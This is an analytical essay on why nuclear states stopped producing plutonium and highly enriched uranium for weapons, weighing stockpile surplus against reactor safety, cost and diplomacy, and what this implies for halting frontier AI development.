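# Why nuclear states halted fissile production only once their stockpiles were surplus, and what that implies for halting frontier AI

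## Fissile material and the production halts

Fissile materials can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Every nuclear arsenal depends on a stock of plutonium, highly enriched uranium (HEU), or both. By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had publicly announced that they had stopped making these materials for weapons. China had also stopped but had not announced it. The other four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, have not declared a halt, and all four probably still make plutonium for weapons.

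The five states may have halted production because they already held more material than their warheads would ever need, and so gave up little by stopping. Alternatively, unsafe reactors and tight budgets may have forced the decision, or diplomacy may have. The reason matters for judging whether any state would halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the work of building better ones. A state that did so today would be giving up something it still wants more of. If nuclear states stopped making fissile material only once they no longer needed more, their example is weak evidence that governments can stop in time.

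### Making plutonium and HEU

Both materials start as natural uranium, which is almost entirely the isotope uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, now almost always with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Most power reactors use uranium with up to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as HEU, and weapon designers usually want more than 90 percent. The 20 percent line is partly a convention. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, cites studies showing that uranium enriched above 10 percent could make a practical weapon.

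Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. Weapon designers prefer a mixture with more than 90 percent plutonium-239, because that isotope gives off relatively little heat and radiation. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel is only 50 to 60 percent plutonium-239, but even a first-generation bomb design could use it.

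The same kinds of plant make material for power stations, submarines and bombs. A country can stop producing material for weapons and keep all its centrifuges running, which is one reason the dates of the halts are hard to determine.

*Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, uses averages of 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) per weapon. The panel is an independent group of arms-control experts from seventeen countries, and most public figures on these stocks are based on its estimates. At those rates, a tonne of plutonium is enough for about 330 warheads and a tonne of HEU for about 40. The 25-kilogram figure is generous, since a simple bomb can be made with less. Advanced arsenals use HEU mainly in the second stage of thermonuclear weapons, whose first stage typically contains plutonium,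 so a modern warhead may need both materials, and the scarcer one limits how many can be built.

Neither plutonium-239 nor uranium-235 decays fast enough to matter to a government. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a tonne of it loses roughly 3 kilograms in a century, and uranium-235 decays far more slowly. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's yield, is the exception in a nuclear arsenal. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so a state has to keep replacing it, sometimes in the same reactors that once made plutonium. But tritium is not a fissile material, so a state can halt fissile production and still make it.

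Dismantling warheads also returns plutonium and HEU to a state's stock. The state can then put the material into new weapons, set it aside or dispose of it. Russia converted about 500 tonnes of weapons HEU into fuel for American power stations. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials observes that most of the post-Cold War reductions in weapons plutonium reclassified the material rather than eliminating it. According to the panel's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, the French government intends to make new warheads, as necessary, from material it recovered when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s.

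Put together, these facts give the word "surplus" a fairly exact meaning. Let *S* be a state's stock of one material, *N* the number of warheads it has or plans to have, *m* the amount in each warhead and *R* a working reserve. Then:

surplus = *S* − (*N* × *m* + *R*)

Because *S* barely decays, a state can create a surplus by cutting *N*, without producing more material. Retiring 1,000 warheads would free about 3 tonnes of plutonium at the panel's average per warhead, roughly equal to China's entire weapons stock. The marginal value of plutonium, meaning what one more tonne is worth to the state, then falls.

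Physics fixes *m* within limits, but governments choose *N* and *R*, so surplus is partly a political judgement. A government that has decided to disarm will have a surplus as a result, while one that fears a future arms race can define the same stock as barely adequate. It matters whether a government judged its stock to be surplus before or after it decided to stop production.

### Halts, declarations and a treaty

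A production halt occurs when a state stops making fissile material for weapons, whether or not it announces the decision. A declared moratorium is a public statement that production has ended, which binds the state politically but not legally. A cutoff is an agreement among several states to stop production, usually with inspections. Podvig (2024), in *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*, notes that no international agreement currently limits the production of fissile material for weapons, and that some states that have stopped production keep the capability.

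The UN General Assembly called for a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate two years later, but substantive negotiations have never begun. The 65-member conference works by consensus. Pakistan has withheld its consent because a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stockpile, as the Arms Control Association explains in *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*.

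The halts were therefore separate national decisions. The table gives the year each state stopped producing fissile material for weapons, with a second year where sources differ. The stock figures, from Kristensen and Korda, are the amounts in weapons or available for them at the start of 2025.

| State | Plutonium production for weapons ended | HEU production for weapons ended | Declaration | Plutonium stock (tonnes) | HEU stock (tonnes) |
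|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1988 (or 1987) | 1964 | 1992 | 38.4 | 361 |
| Russia | 1994 | 1988 | 1989 for HEU, 1994 for plutonium | 88 ± 8 | 672 ± 120 |
| Britain | 1995 (or 1989) | 1962 (or 1963) | 1995 | 3.2 | 22 |
| France | 1992 | 1996 | 1996 | 6 ± 1 | 25 ± 6 |
| China | 1991 (or 1990) | 1987 (or as late as 1989) | None | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 14 ± 3 |
| India | Continuing | Continuing, for naval fuel | None | 0.73 ± 0.17 | None for weapons |
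| Pakistan | Continuing | Continuing | None | 0.62 ± 0.21 | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| Israel | Continuing | Unknown | None | 0.87 ± 0.1 | 0.3 |
| North Korea | Continuing | Uncertain | None | 0.04 | Uncertain, perhaps 0.3 to 1.9 |

The declarations are poor evidence of when governments decided to stop production, because governments make them after production has already stopped. The United States announced in 1992 that it would make no more plutonium or HEU for weapons, four years after it had last made the plutonium and 28 years after it had last made the HEU.

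The International Panel on Fissile Materials does not count material as "available for weapons" if it comes from civilian programmes or if a state has promised not to put it back into warheads. The Russian figure therefore excludes 25 tonnes of plutonium that Moscow pledged to keep out of military use, but a Russian law of October 2025 may have withdrawn that pledge.

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for Russian HEU has an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way, which is more than the combined holdings of every state other than Russia and the United States. A 2014 analysis suggests that France's HEU stock could be 10 tonnes or less, well under half the figure in the table. The broad picture of two giant stockpiles and several small ones still holds, but it would be unwise to base an argument about French motives on the French figure.

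### Why the dates disagree

Most of the conflicts between lists arise because they count different events. American HEU is the clearest case. Kristensen and Korda give 1992 as the end of production, which is correct for all HEU. But the United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and afterwards made HEU chiefly to fuel naval reactors. Reading 1992 as the end of production for weapons puts that halt almost three decades too late and wrongly ties it to the end of the Cold War.

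The SIPRI chapter lists Russian HEU production as continuing because Russia still makes the material for naval and other reactors, although the Soviet Union stopped making it for weapons in 1988. The chapter dates the end of Russian plutonium production to 2010, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 1994. Both dates are defensible. Russia's last plutonium-production reactor ran until April 2010, but a 1997 agreement with the United States bars Russia from making weapons with the roughly 15 tonnes of plutonium it had produced since the start of 1995. The table uses 1994 because the question here is when states stopped producing for weapons.

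The one-year difference over American plutonium matters less, since reactors shut down in both 1987 and 1988. The disagreement over British plutonium is more of a problem because the Soviet Union collapsed between the two proposed dates. The Arms Control Association puts the end of production in 1989, while Kristensen and Korda put it in 1995, the year of Britain's declaration. An account of British motives that depends on the Soviet collapse therefore works only with the later date.

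China publishes neither its military stocks nor the date when it stopped adding to them, so outside analysts have to infer both. The current SIPRI chapter dates the end of HEU production to 1987, while the previous year's edition, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, gave 1987–89. The Arms Control Association gives 1991 for plutonium in its text but 1990 in its table. These differences are small, and on any of these dates China stopped before it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. When it stopped, it made no public promise that it would break by resuming production. It is unclear whether the halt still holds. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, thinks that China's new enrichment capacity probably serves its weapons build-up as well as its power stations.

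The states that never declared a halt are continuing quite different activities. Pakistan makes both HEU and plutonium for weapons. India makes plutonium for weapons, but analysts believe its HEU, enriched to 30 to 45 percent, is for submarine reactors. Israel may have used its Dimona reactor part of the time since 1997 to make tritium. In North Korea, *N. Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex expansion may boost weapons-grade uranium production* (The Korea Times, November 2026) reported satellite evidence of a large new hall at the Yongbyon enrichment plant. The American institute that studied the images listed weapons-grade uranium production as one of several possible purposes.

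### Was surplus necessary, or was it enough?

The table fits the surplus explanation but does little to prove it. Every state that has stopped making plutonium holds almost 3 tonnes or more for weapons, and every state that still makes it holds less than one. But these are the stocks of 2025, decades after the decisions were made, and whether a stock was surplus depends on the arsenal its owner wanted at the time. Even 30 tonnes may not be enough for a state with a new missile programme, though 3 tonnes may be plenty for one with modest plans.

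The claim also has a stronger and a weaker version, which need different evidence. The first version is that surplus was necessary, meaning that no state stopped production until it had more material than it needed. A single clear case of a state that halted while it still wanted more would refute this. Britain stopped making its own HEU in the early 1960s, but it isn't a clear case because it has received HEU for military purposes from the United States, and a state with a willing supplier can stop production and still obtain material.

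On the second reading, surplus was enough by itself to make a state stop producing. Evidence against this reading would be a state that kept producing for years after it had a surplus, and stopped only because of a reactor accident, a budget cut or intervention by a treaty partner. Such a case would not count against the first reading, because surplus could have been necessary for every halt without causing any of them.

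The first reading has the harsher implication for AI. If states never give up a strategic technology until more of it has stopped being useful to them, then an AI halt has to wait until further capability looks worthless, and nobody can say when that would be or whether the danger would come first. The second reading implies much less, because even if a surplus reliably leads to a halt, other things could lead to one too.

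## The case that surplus made the halts cheap

A government with all the plutonium it needs gains nothing by making more. That is the core of the surplus explanation, and simple arithmetic is enough to set it out. Suppose a state plans to build *B* new warheads over the next few years and to retire *D* old ones, with an amount *m* of plutonium in each. It already holds an amount *F* outside its warheads and wants to keep a working reserve *R*. Then:

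new production needed = (*B* − *D*) × *m* + *R* − *F*

When the answer is zero or less, a running reactor only adds plutonium that nobody plans to use. This calculation is the earlier definition of surplus with the sign reversed and the stock split into plutonium inside warheads and plutonium outside them. The split shows that only net growth in the arsenal uses up the plutonium outside warheads. A state can build a thousand new warheads a year without any new plutonium if it retires as many old ones.

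On this account, a state with a surplus gives up little by halting production. It loses output it had no use for, saves the cost of running the reactors, and can start again if its plans change. Its leaders do not have to trust their rivals or want fewer weapons to halt.

### The American figures

Cochran (1988), in *The Draft Environmental Impact Statement on the Special Isotope Separation Facility*, applied much the same reasoning to the United States. In March 1988 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, testified against a proposed plant in Idaho that would have used lasers to turn lower-grade plutonium into weapon-grade plutonium. The plant would have cost about $1 billion to build.

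He put the American stock of weapon-grade plutonium at about 100 tonnes. Roughly 85 tonnes was in 23,400 warheads, an average of 3.6 kilograms each, and the other 15 tonnes was available for new ones. The military recovered nearly 6 tonnes a year by retiring some 1,600 warheads. That was about nine times what the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, then the country's largest plutonium producer, could make. The reactor could produce at most 0.6 to 0.7 tonnes a year, enough for about 180 warheads, or less than 1 percent of the arsenal.

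The comparison with retirements is weaker than it looks. Most of those 6 tonnes went into replacement warheads, as Cochran acknowledged, so only a small part was spare. He was also campaigning against a plutonium plant, which gave him a reason to make the stock look large.

Later official accounts provide figures for a check. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) lists retirements by year. *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, gives the size of the arsenal. *DOE Facilities*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's 1996 history of the programme, gives the plutonium stock in September 1994. Production had ended six years earlier, so the total in 1988 would have been similar.

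| | Cochran's figure | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | About 100 tonnes | 85.0 tonnes |
| Warheads in 1986 | 23,400 | 23,317 |
| Warheads retired per year | About 1,600 | About 1,260 (average for 1981–87) |
| Change in the arsenal from 1983 to 1987 or 1988 | Down 3 percent | Up 1 percent by 1987, back to the 1983 level by 1988 |

Cochran's figure of 100 tonnes for American weapon-grade plutonium was about 15 tonnes too high, though it nearly matched the 99.5-tonne total for all grades. His warhead count was good, but his figure for retired warheads was too high, even though the official figure includes warheads that the military withdrew only to modify.

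The net figures weaken his comparison further. Between 1981 and 1987 the military retired 8,820 warheads, yet the arsenal shrank by only 529, so about 8,300 warheads must have entered or re-entered it. At 3.6 kilograms each, a reduction of 529 warheads frees 1.9 tonnes of plutonium over seven years, or less than 0.3 tonnes a year, which is under half of what the N Reactor could make. Cochran expected newer warheads to contain somewhat more plutonium than older ones, and an extra 230 grams in each would have used up all the plutonium freed.

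Cochran's average of 3.6 kilograms cannot be right either. It would put 85 tonnes inside warheads, the whole official stock of weapon-grade plutonium, leaving nothing for the scrap and reserves that everyone agreed existed. At the 3 kilograms per weapon that the International Panel on Fissile Materials uses, the warheads contained about 70 tonnes, and about 15 tonnes were outside them. The Department of Energy reported 66.1 tonnes in the stockpile and at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles warheads, in 1994, which fits the lower average much better. His two overestimates cancel out, so *F* is still about 15 tonnes.

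With the arsenal flat, *B* equals *D* and the formula reduces to *R* − *F*. The United States needed new plutonium only if it wanted a reserve of more than 15 tonnes. Some of the material was not ready for use, because the department had a backlog of plutonium scrap that its recovery plants could barely keep from growing. Cochran estimated the usable reserve at more than 5 tonnes, enough for about 1,700 warheads at 3 kilograms each. His conclusion therefore holds for a steady arsenal, mainly because of the plutonium already outside warheads rather than the large flow from retirements.

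### Plutonium for warheads that nobody built

Much of that 15 tonnes came from bad forecasting. The Energy and Defense Departments set plutonium targets each year from a classified plan of the warheads they expected to build and retire. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, the senior Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, examined this plan in an October 1987 report, *The Plutonium Cushion*. In the extracts Cochran gives, Hatfield found that the plan had overstated warhead production in each of the previous six years, sometimes by a factor of two. A five-year projection from 1983 was too high by 35 percent on average. Reactors kept making plutonium for the planned warheads, and the excess was the "cushion" of his title.

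Under Reagan, the United States produced about as much plutonium as it would have needed for an expected expansion of its arsenal that did not happen. In 1983 the Energy Department expected the arsenal to grow by 13 percent, or roughly 3,000 warheads, within about five years, which would have required 9 to 11 tonnes of plutonium. Cochran and Reicher (1989), in their House testimony *The Special Isotope Separation (SIS) Plant*, estimated that reactors had added some 10 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium during Reagan's presidency.

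Only a few years earlier, the same department had treated plutonium as scarce. *Plutonium Acquisitions* describes how the Department of Energy ran reactors at its Savannah River site in South Carolina from 1981 to make plutonium with only 3 percent plutonium-240, an unwanted isotope. Weapon-grade plutonium must contain less than 7 percent, so operators could mix two parts of this purer product with one part of fuel-grade plutonium, at about 12 percent, and get a weapon-grade blend at 6 percent. Blending upgraded 2.8 tonnes between 1982 and 1990. At Hanford, in 1983 and 1984, staff measured used fuel elements one by one to find those that happened to contain weapon-grade plutonium, and recovered 425 kilograms.

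In February 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told a House subcommittee that the country was "awash in plutonium" and had more than it needed, according to press reports that Cochran quotes. If 10 tonnes is the right figure for new production, the stock had grown by perhaps an eighth since the start of the decade, far less than the forecast had changed.

The stock-to-arsenal ratio is the number of warheads a state's plutonium could supply divided by the number it has. At 3 kilograms each, 85 tonnes would supply about 28,300 warheads, which is 1.2 times the 23,205 in the American arsenal in 1988. "Awash" is a strong word for a surplus of a fifth. Herrington had a reason to stress the glut, because he was explaining why he would not restart the N Reactor. But admitting to a glut also made it harder to justify the laser plant his department was asking Congress for. His undersecretary, Joseph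 Salgado, said that two years without plutonium production would not harm national defence.

Surplus is a good explanation for why officials left the N Reactor off, but a poor one for why it went off in the first place. The reactor stopped for safety work in the winter of 1986–87, nine or ten months before Hatfield's report came out. The decision to mothball it followed in February 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial Hanford Reactor to Be Mothballed*, the department justified that decision by finding that the plutonium stock would meet foreseeable demand for new weapons. At Savannah River, Herrington planned to raise the power of the remaining reactors even after calling the country awash in plutonium. The last two producing reactors there shut down that summer over safety concerns, not because anyone had decided to end plutonium production.

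### The option to start again

Stopping also gave up little because the government could undo it. The department put the N Reactor in "cold standby", with its fuel removed and its equipment maintained, and estimated that a restart would take two to three years. It had spent more than $100 million on upgrades and expected to spend $70 million in fiscal 1990 to keep the option open. Mothballing the reactor would save about $150 million in operating costs in the next fiscal year but eliminate 3,300 jobs. The option to restart had limited value, though, because decades of radiation had made the reactor's graphite core swell, and officials expected the reactor to last less than ten more years even if they restarted it.

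Cochran listed seven other ways to get plutonium in an emergency, because Herrington had begun to defend the laser plant as an "insurance policy" and Cochran wanted to show that the country already had one. The military could retire obsolete warheads early, and Cochran and Reicher calculated that retiring 300 of them would yield as much plutonium as the laser plant could in a year. Better scrap recovery would release more, and a half-scale version of the laser plant was already under construction in California. Cochran also argued that modern strategic warheads could use fuel-grade plutonium directly, without new tests. That claim relied on his inference about how secret weapons worked, but the broader argument doesn't depend on it.

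The department wanted more than insurance. Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones* reported in 1988 that the department was seeking new reactors to make plutonium and tritium. Congress was less convinced about the laser plant and postponed its construction until at least March 1989. Because of the surplus, legislators could put off a costly project without deciding whether the country would ever make plutonium again.

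The large American surplus came later, from deep cuts in the arsenal. NNSA counts 10,979 warheads in 1994, less than half the 1988 figure. That drop raised the stock-to-arsenal ratio from 1.2 to 2.6. After the Energy and Defense Departments compared the stock with military needs, the Department of Energy declared 38 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium excess. Allender, Koenig and Davies give a later total of 61.5 tonnes permanently excess to weapons use, counting all grades.

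By then another tonne of plutonium had negative value. *Plutonium and International Security* (Gibbons 1994), testimony by President Clinton's science adviser, described excess plutonium as a security, economic and environmental liability. Thieves might steal it, and it was so hard to turn into reactor fuel that the fuel could not compete with ordinary uranium even if the plutonium were free. Any way of getting rid of it would cost money. Gibbons said the Clinton administration had good reason to want production to end everywhere, and that it had just persuaded Russia to agree in principle to close its remaining military plutonium reactors.

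The cuts came after American reactors stopped in 1988, so they cannot explain the shutdown, though they do help to explain why nobody restarted the reactors. Declaring plutonium excess did little to remove it. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States releases an update of its plutonium inventory* (2012), the total stock in 2009 was still 95.4 tonnes, only 4.1 tonnes below the 1994 figure.

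### Gorbachev's announcement

Western governments used the surplus argument when the Soviet Union announced a halt. In a speech at London's Guildhall on 7 April 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev said that his country would stop making weapon-grade uranium that year. He added that it had shut one plutonium reactor in 1987 and would shut two more by the end of 1990 without replacing them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Uranium Output Ending, Gorbachev Says*, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London doubted that anyone expected the move to affect the Soviet ability to make weapons. Experts pointed out that the Soviet Union already had enough material and could reuse material from the missile warheads it was giving up under the INF Treaty.

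State Department spokesman Richard Boucher objected that the Soviet Union would keep substantial means of producing nuclear materials. The objection was fair, since the closures Gorbachev had listed would leave some plutonium reactors running.

Margaret Thatcher put more weight on the stockpile. Three weeks later, an MP asked what response she had made to Gorbachev, and her written reply in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, was "None." She explained that the decision left Soviet weapons capability unchanged because the country held stocks of both materials and neither "decays significantly". She added that some plutonium reactors would stay open.

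Her reasoning was sound. Russia's present HEU stock and the 500 tonnes it has since turned into reactor fuel imply that the Soviet Union held more than 1,000 tonnes in 1989. That was enough for more than 40,000 weapons at the panel's figure of 25 kilograms each. Analysts now think the Soviet Union had already stopped producing HEU for weapons in 1988, before Gorbachev promised to stop.

The Western reactions are better evidence about the value of the offer than about Soviet motives. Boucher and Thatcher also had a reason to play it down, because Gorbachev used the same speech to press NATO to give up its planned new short-range missiles. Still, their reactions show a weakness in any halt that rests on surplus: if the other side can see that a state gives up nothing by stopping, it feels no need to reciprocate. Gorbachev called the move a major step towards ending all production for weapons,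 but Thatcher thought it required no response. Neither the American nor the British reaction dwelt on the fact that the United States had made no plutonium for weapons since the previous summer.

### Britain and France

Thatcher's argument applied just as well to Britain. In 2025, Britain's military stock of 3.2 tonnes of plutonium was enough for almost 1,100 warheads at 3 kilograms each, and France's 6 tonnes was enough for about 2,000. Neither country has made plutonium for weapons since its halt, so each must have had at least about as much when it stopped. Public estimates have never put either arsenal above about 550 warheads, so Britain had enough plutonium for roughly twice its largest arsenal, and France had enough for between three and four times its largest. By this measure, both had a larger surplus when they stopped than the United States had in 1988.

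The evidence on uranium is less clear. Britain's 22 tonnes of HEU would supply about 880 weapons at 25 kilograms each, but some of it came from the United States. According to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*, Britain sent the United States 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1959 and 1980 and received 7.5 tonnes of HEU and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Britain traded plutonium it could spare for materials it could not easily make, although much of that plutonium was fuel-grade and less useful in a bomb.

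France has no such supplier. The usual estimate of its HEU stock, 25 tonnes, would be enough for about 1,000 weapons, but if the stock is 10 tonnes or less, it would be enough for no more than 400. That would have been too few for the French arsenal at its largest and perhaps barely enough for a smaller one. France completed its moratorium when it stopped making HEU in 1996, so its final halt is the one that surplus explains least securely.

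These estimates show that both countries had enough plutonium to stop making more, but not whether ministers in London or Paris compared stocks with needs before they decided, as American officials did, or whether they would have stopped even without a surplus.

### Tritium, the material that decays

Tritium is a good test of the argument because the same reactors at Savannah River made both it and plutonium. A state must replace about 5.6 percent of its tritium every year, however much it has already made. If surplus is what makes a halt easy, we would expect governments to have accepted the end of plutonium production but fought to restore the supply of tritium.

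Cochran and Reicher told Congress in March 1989 that the United States had made no new plutonium since the previous June and that this had caused no alarm, while the loss of tritium production over the same period had caused widespread concern. The contrast helped their case against a plant that could make only plutonium. But the closures had stopped production of both materials at once and for the same reasons, so neither safety nor cost can explain the different responses.

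The government's later conduct supports them. It kept one Savannah River reactor, the K Reactor, in cold standby after 1992 in case it needed tritium. The Department of Energy told Congress in 1991 that it was still planning a new production reactor for the next century. The Working Group on Plutonium Disposition (1994), a committee of American agencies, noted that Congress had ordered a study of reactors that could both dispose of surplus plutonium and make tritium.

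Tritium also shows a limit to the argument. The United States badly wanted more of it but stopped making it anyway, because its reactors were no longer fit to run. Demand for tritium did lead the government to look for a replacement source, whereas it soon stopped looking for a new source of plutonium.

Cuts in the arsenal delayed the need for new tritium by offsetting its decay, but a simple estimate suggests they did so for only about fifteen years. Suppose the tritium stock of 1988 was just enough for that year's 23,205 warheads. By 2000 half of it would have been left, enough for about 11,600 warheads, and NNSA counts 10,577 in that year. By 2003 the remaining tritium would have covered about 9,800 warheads, fewer than the 10,027 in the arsenal. The estimate is rough, because the 1988 stock may have included a reserve and because NNSA's totals include inactive warheads, which have their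 tritium removed. The government began making tritium again in 2003, in a commercial power reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

US demand for tritium has not fallen since. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group that studies nuclear policy, NNSA planned to put more tritium in each weapon so that weapons would need less frequent maintenance and work more reliably. The draft cutoff treaty that the United States presented in Geneva in 2006 would have banned the production of plutonium and HEU for weapons, but not of tritium. The United States had more plutonium and HEU than it needed, but it had just resumed making tritium, which decays.

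## The case that safety, cost and diplomacy ended production

The United States shut down its last three production reactors in 1988 because they were unsafe, and the Energy Department expected to restart them. If safety was the only reason, no American leader chose to stop making plutonium. The halt became policy only when President George H. W. Bush announced it in July 1992. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents on earlier cutoff proposals, attributes the 1988 shutdown mainly to environmental problems. On this view, cost then kept the reactors shut, and diplomacy gave governments a reason to make their halts official.

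### Unsafe reactors

The N Reactor at Hanford came under scrutiny after the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, where the reactor also used graphite to slow neutrons. Most safety experts thought the N Reactor had few of Chernobyl's weaknesses. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a federal panel, had already warned in 1966 that it was riskier to run than a civilian reactor and that only the military's need for plutonium justified the risk.

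Energy Secretary Herrington appointed a new panel to review the reactor. Its chairman, Louis Roddis, a former president of the utility Consolidated Edison, wanted the department to close the reactor permanently "unless a positive determination is made" that national security required its plutonium (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

The department chose to repair the reactor. Officials announced a six-month shutdown and $50 million of safety work, and conceded that the reactor would have to close for good as early as 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. Engineers installed a system to purge the explosive hydrogen that might form if cooling water reached the graphite. According to the Hanford Site, the reactor stopped for maintenance, refuelling and safety upgrades, which suggests that its operators expected to restart it, but it never ran again.

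The five reactors at Savannah River had started up between 1953 and 1955, and by the mid-1980s they were wearing out. C Reactor closed in 1985 (according to the Department of Energy) or 1986 (according to Nuclear Engineering International) after its heat exchangers leaked repeatedly. The Reagan administration wanted to restart L Reactor in 1983. It had been idle since 1968, and a Natural Resources Defense Council lawsuit over its safety delayed the restart by two years. The Department of Energy later ran the Savannah River reactors at lower power because it doubted that their emergency cooling could cope with a severe accident. L Reactor shut down again in June 1988 and P Reactor in August, and K Reactor stopped the same year.

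The state of the leftover plutonium also suggests that nobody had planned to stop production, since a government that meant to stop would probably have prepared somewhere to put it. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that much of the plutonium was in the wrong form or packaging for long storage when weapons production ended. Workers had left some of it touching plastic, which could make the containers leak or burst. The department had never needed to store plutonium for long because it had always recycled it into new warheads.

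### The price of new plants

By February 1989 every American plant for making plutonium, tritium or HEU was idle and needed extensive repairs. The department estimated that new and upgraded plants would cost up to $52 billion over 20 years, excluding the cleanup of toxic waste at the old ones (Smith, 1989, *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*, Washington Post). The department wanted to restart three reactors at Savannah River, build up to five new ones there and in Idaho, and spend $1 billion modernising an HEU factory in Tennessee. It also still wanted the Idaho laser plant that Cochran opposed.

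Clean-up soon competed with production for money. James Watkins, Herrington's successor, asked Congress for $11.8 billion for defence nuclear work in fiscal 1992. *Atomic Energy Defense Activities (050 Account)* (Watkins, 1991) allotted $3.7 billion of this to clean-up and waste, about $1 billion more than the year before. Watkins had limited control over clean-up spending because the department was entering binding agreements with state and federal regulators at more and more sites. He decided he could no longer afford two new production reactors and would build only one.

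That reactor was mainly for tritium, which the government badly wanted. A tight budget could therefore limit production of a material that was not in surplus, although in this case it shrank the plan without ending it.

### The ban that the Bush administration opposed

Arms-control groups saw the idle plants as an opportunity to propose a two-year moratorium on plutonium production, followed by a treaty that also covered HEU. With no American reactor running, a ban on plutonium production would at first have required the Soviet Union, but not the United States, to close working reactors. Bush administration officials counted twelve Soviet reactors that would remain after the closures Gorbachev had announced, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Halting Supply of Nuclear Materials*. The groups' supporters included William Colby, a former CIA director, and Paul Warnke, a former head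 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Representative Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill along these lines in May 1989. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *International Plutonium Control Act* (1989), the government would lose the money to run its plutonium plants six months after the bill became law. To keep the money, the president would have to certify one of three things:

- Moscow had refused to negotiate in good faith.
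- The United States could not confirm that Soviet plutonium plants had stopped.
- The Soviet Union was still getting plutonium from civilian reprocessing plants that were not under joint safeguards.

The funding ban did not apply to tritium, and the government could still recycle plutonium from old warheads.

Wyden and his co-sponsors gave several reasons for the bill. They expected arsenals to shrink and dismantled warheads to supply whatever plutonium the country needed. They wanted to explore a joint shutdown before spending billions to make old plants safe. They also hoped to show other countries that the superpowers were making progress on disarmament. Because surplus, cost and diplomacy all supported the bill, its supporters never had to say which mattered most.

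The administration opposed the bill. The Monitor reported that officials called controls on nuclear materials irrelevant and a distraction from negotiating limits on the weapons themselves. Some doubted that the United States could monitor a ban properly. Others feared that cancelling new plants would eventually leave weapon designers short of plutonium, especially if no treaty cut existing arsenals.

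In July 1989 the House voted 284 to 138 for an amended version. It urged the president to negotiate a verifiable ban and called for a study of whether the two countries could end plutonium production, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Plutonium Production* (1989). In the Senate, Edward Kennedy's attempt to block site preparation for the Idaho laser plant apparently failed, 50 to 49.

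The administration's opposition to a ban complicates the surplus explanation, since it should have been easy to promise not to make more plutonium if more was worth nothing. In 1989 the United States could go for years without new plutonium, but its officials still wanted to be able to make it if arms talks failed. The surplus therefore made it easy to leave the reactors off, but a ban was harder to accept because it would have given up the option to restart production.

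Christopher Paine, who worked for Senator Kennedy at the time, blames the Bush administration's dislike of inspections. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, he recalls that Yeltsin's government offered to disclose its stockpile and accept mutual verification, and that Bush's officials were hostile to the idea. He also says those officials tried for about a year to keep government laboratory scientists away from unofficial meetings with Soviet experts. Paine had campaigned for nuclear limits for years and is not a neutral witness, but his account fits the eventual declaration, which involved no inspections and did not depend on Russia doing the same.

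### Why governments declared their halts

Almost four years passed between the last reactor shutdowns and Bush's declaration on 13 July 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Bush and Yeltsin had just agreed on deep cuts in their arsenals. In June the House had amended its annual defence bill to include a non-binding call to negotiate a ban on further production. K Reactor, which the department had repaired and then run only briefly, went into standby the same month as the declaration.

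In *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Efforts*, Bush (1992) presented the end of production as one of several steps to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He began with the cuts he had agreed on with Yeltsin and warned that demand for such weapons persisted. He did not mention unsafe reactors or surplus plutonium.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave nuclear states a reason to announce an end to fissile production. Article VI commits members to negotiate an early end to the nuclear arms race. The treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. Countries that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons could ask what the nuclear states had done in return, and the nuclear states could point to the end of fissile production, which required little sacrifice.

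Nuclear states also had a reason to support a cutoff treaty, because it could cap the stocks of India, Pakistan and Israel, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had far less fissile material. A government that called for such a cap while still producing fissile material itself would have been easy to dismiss.

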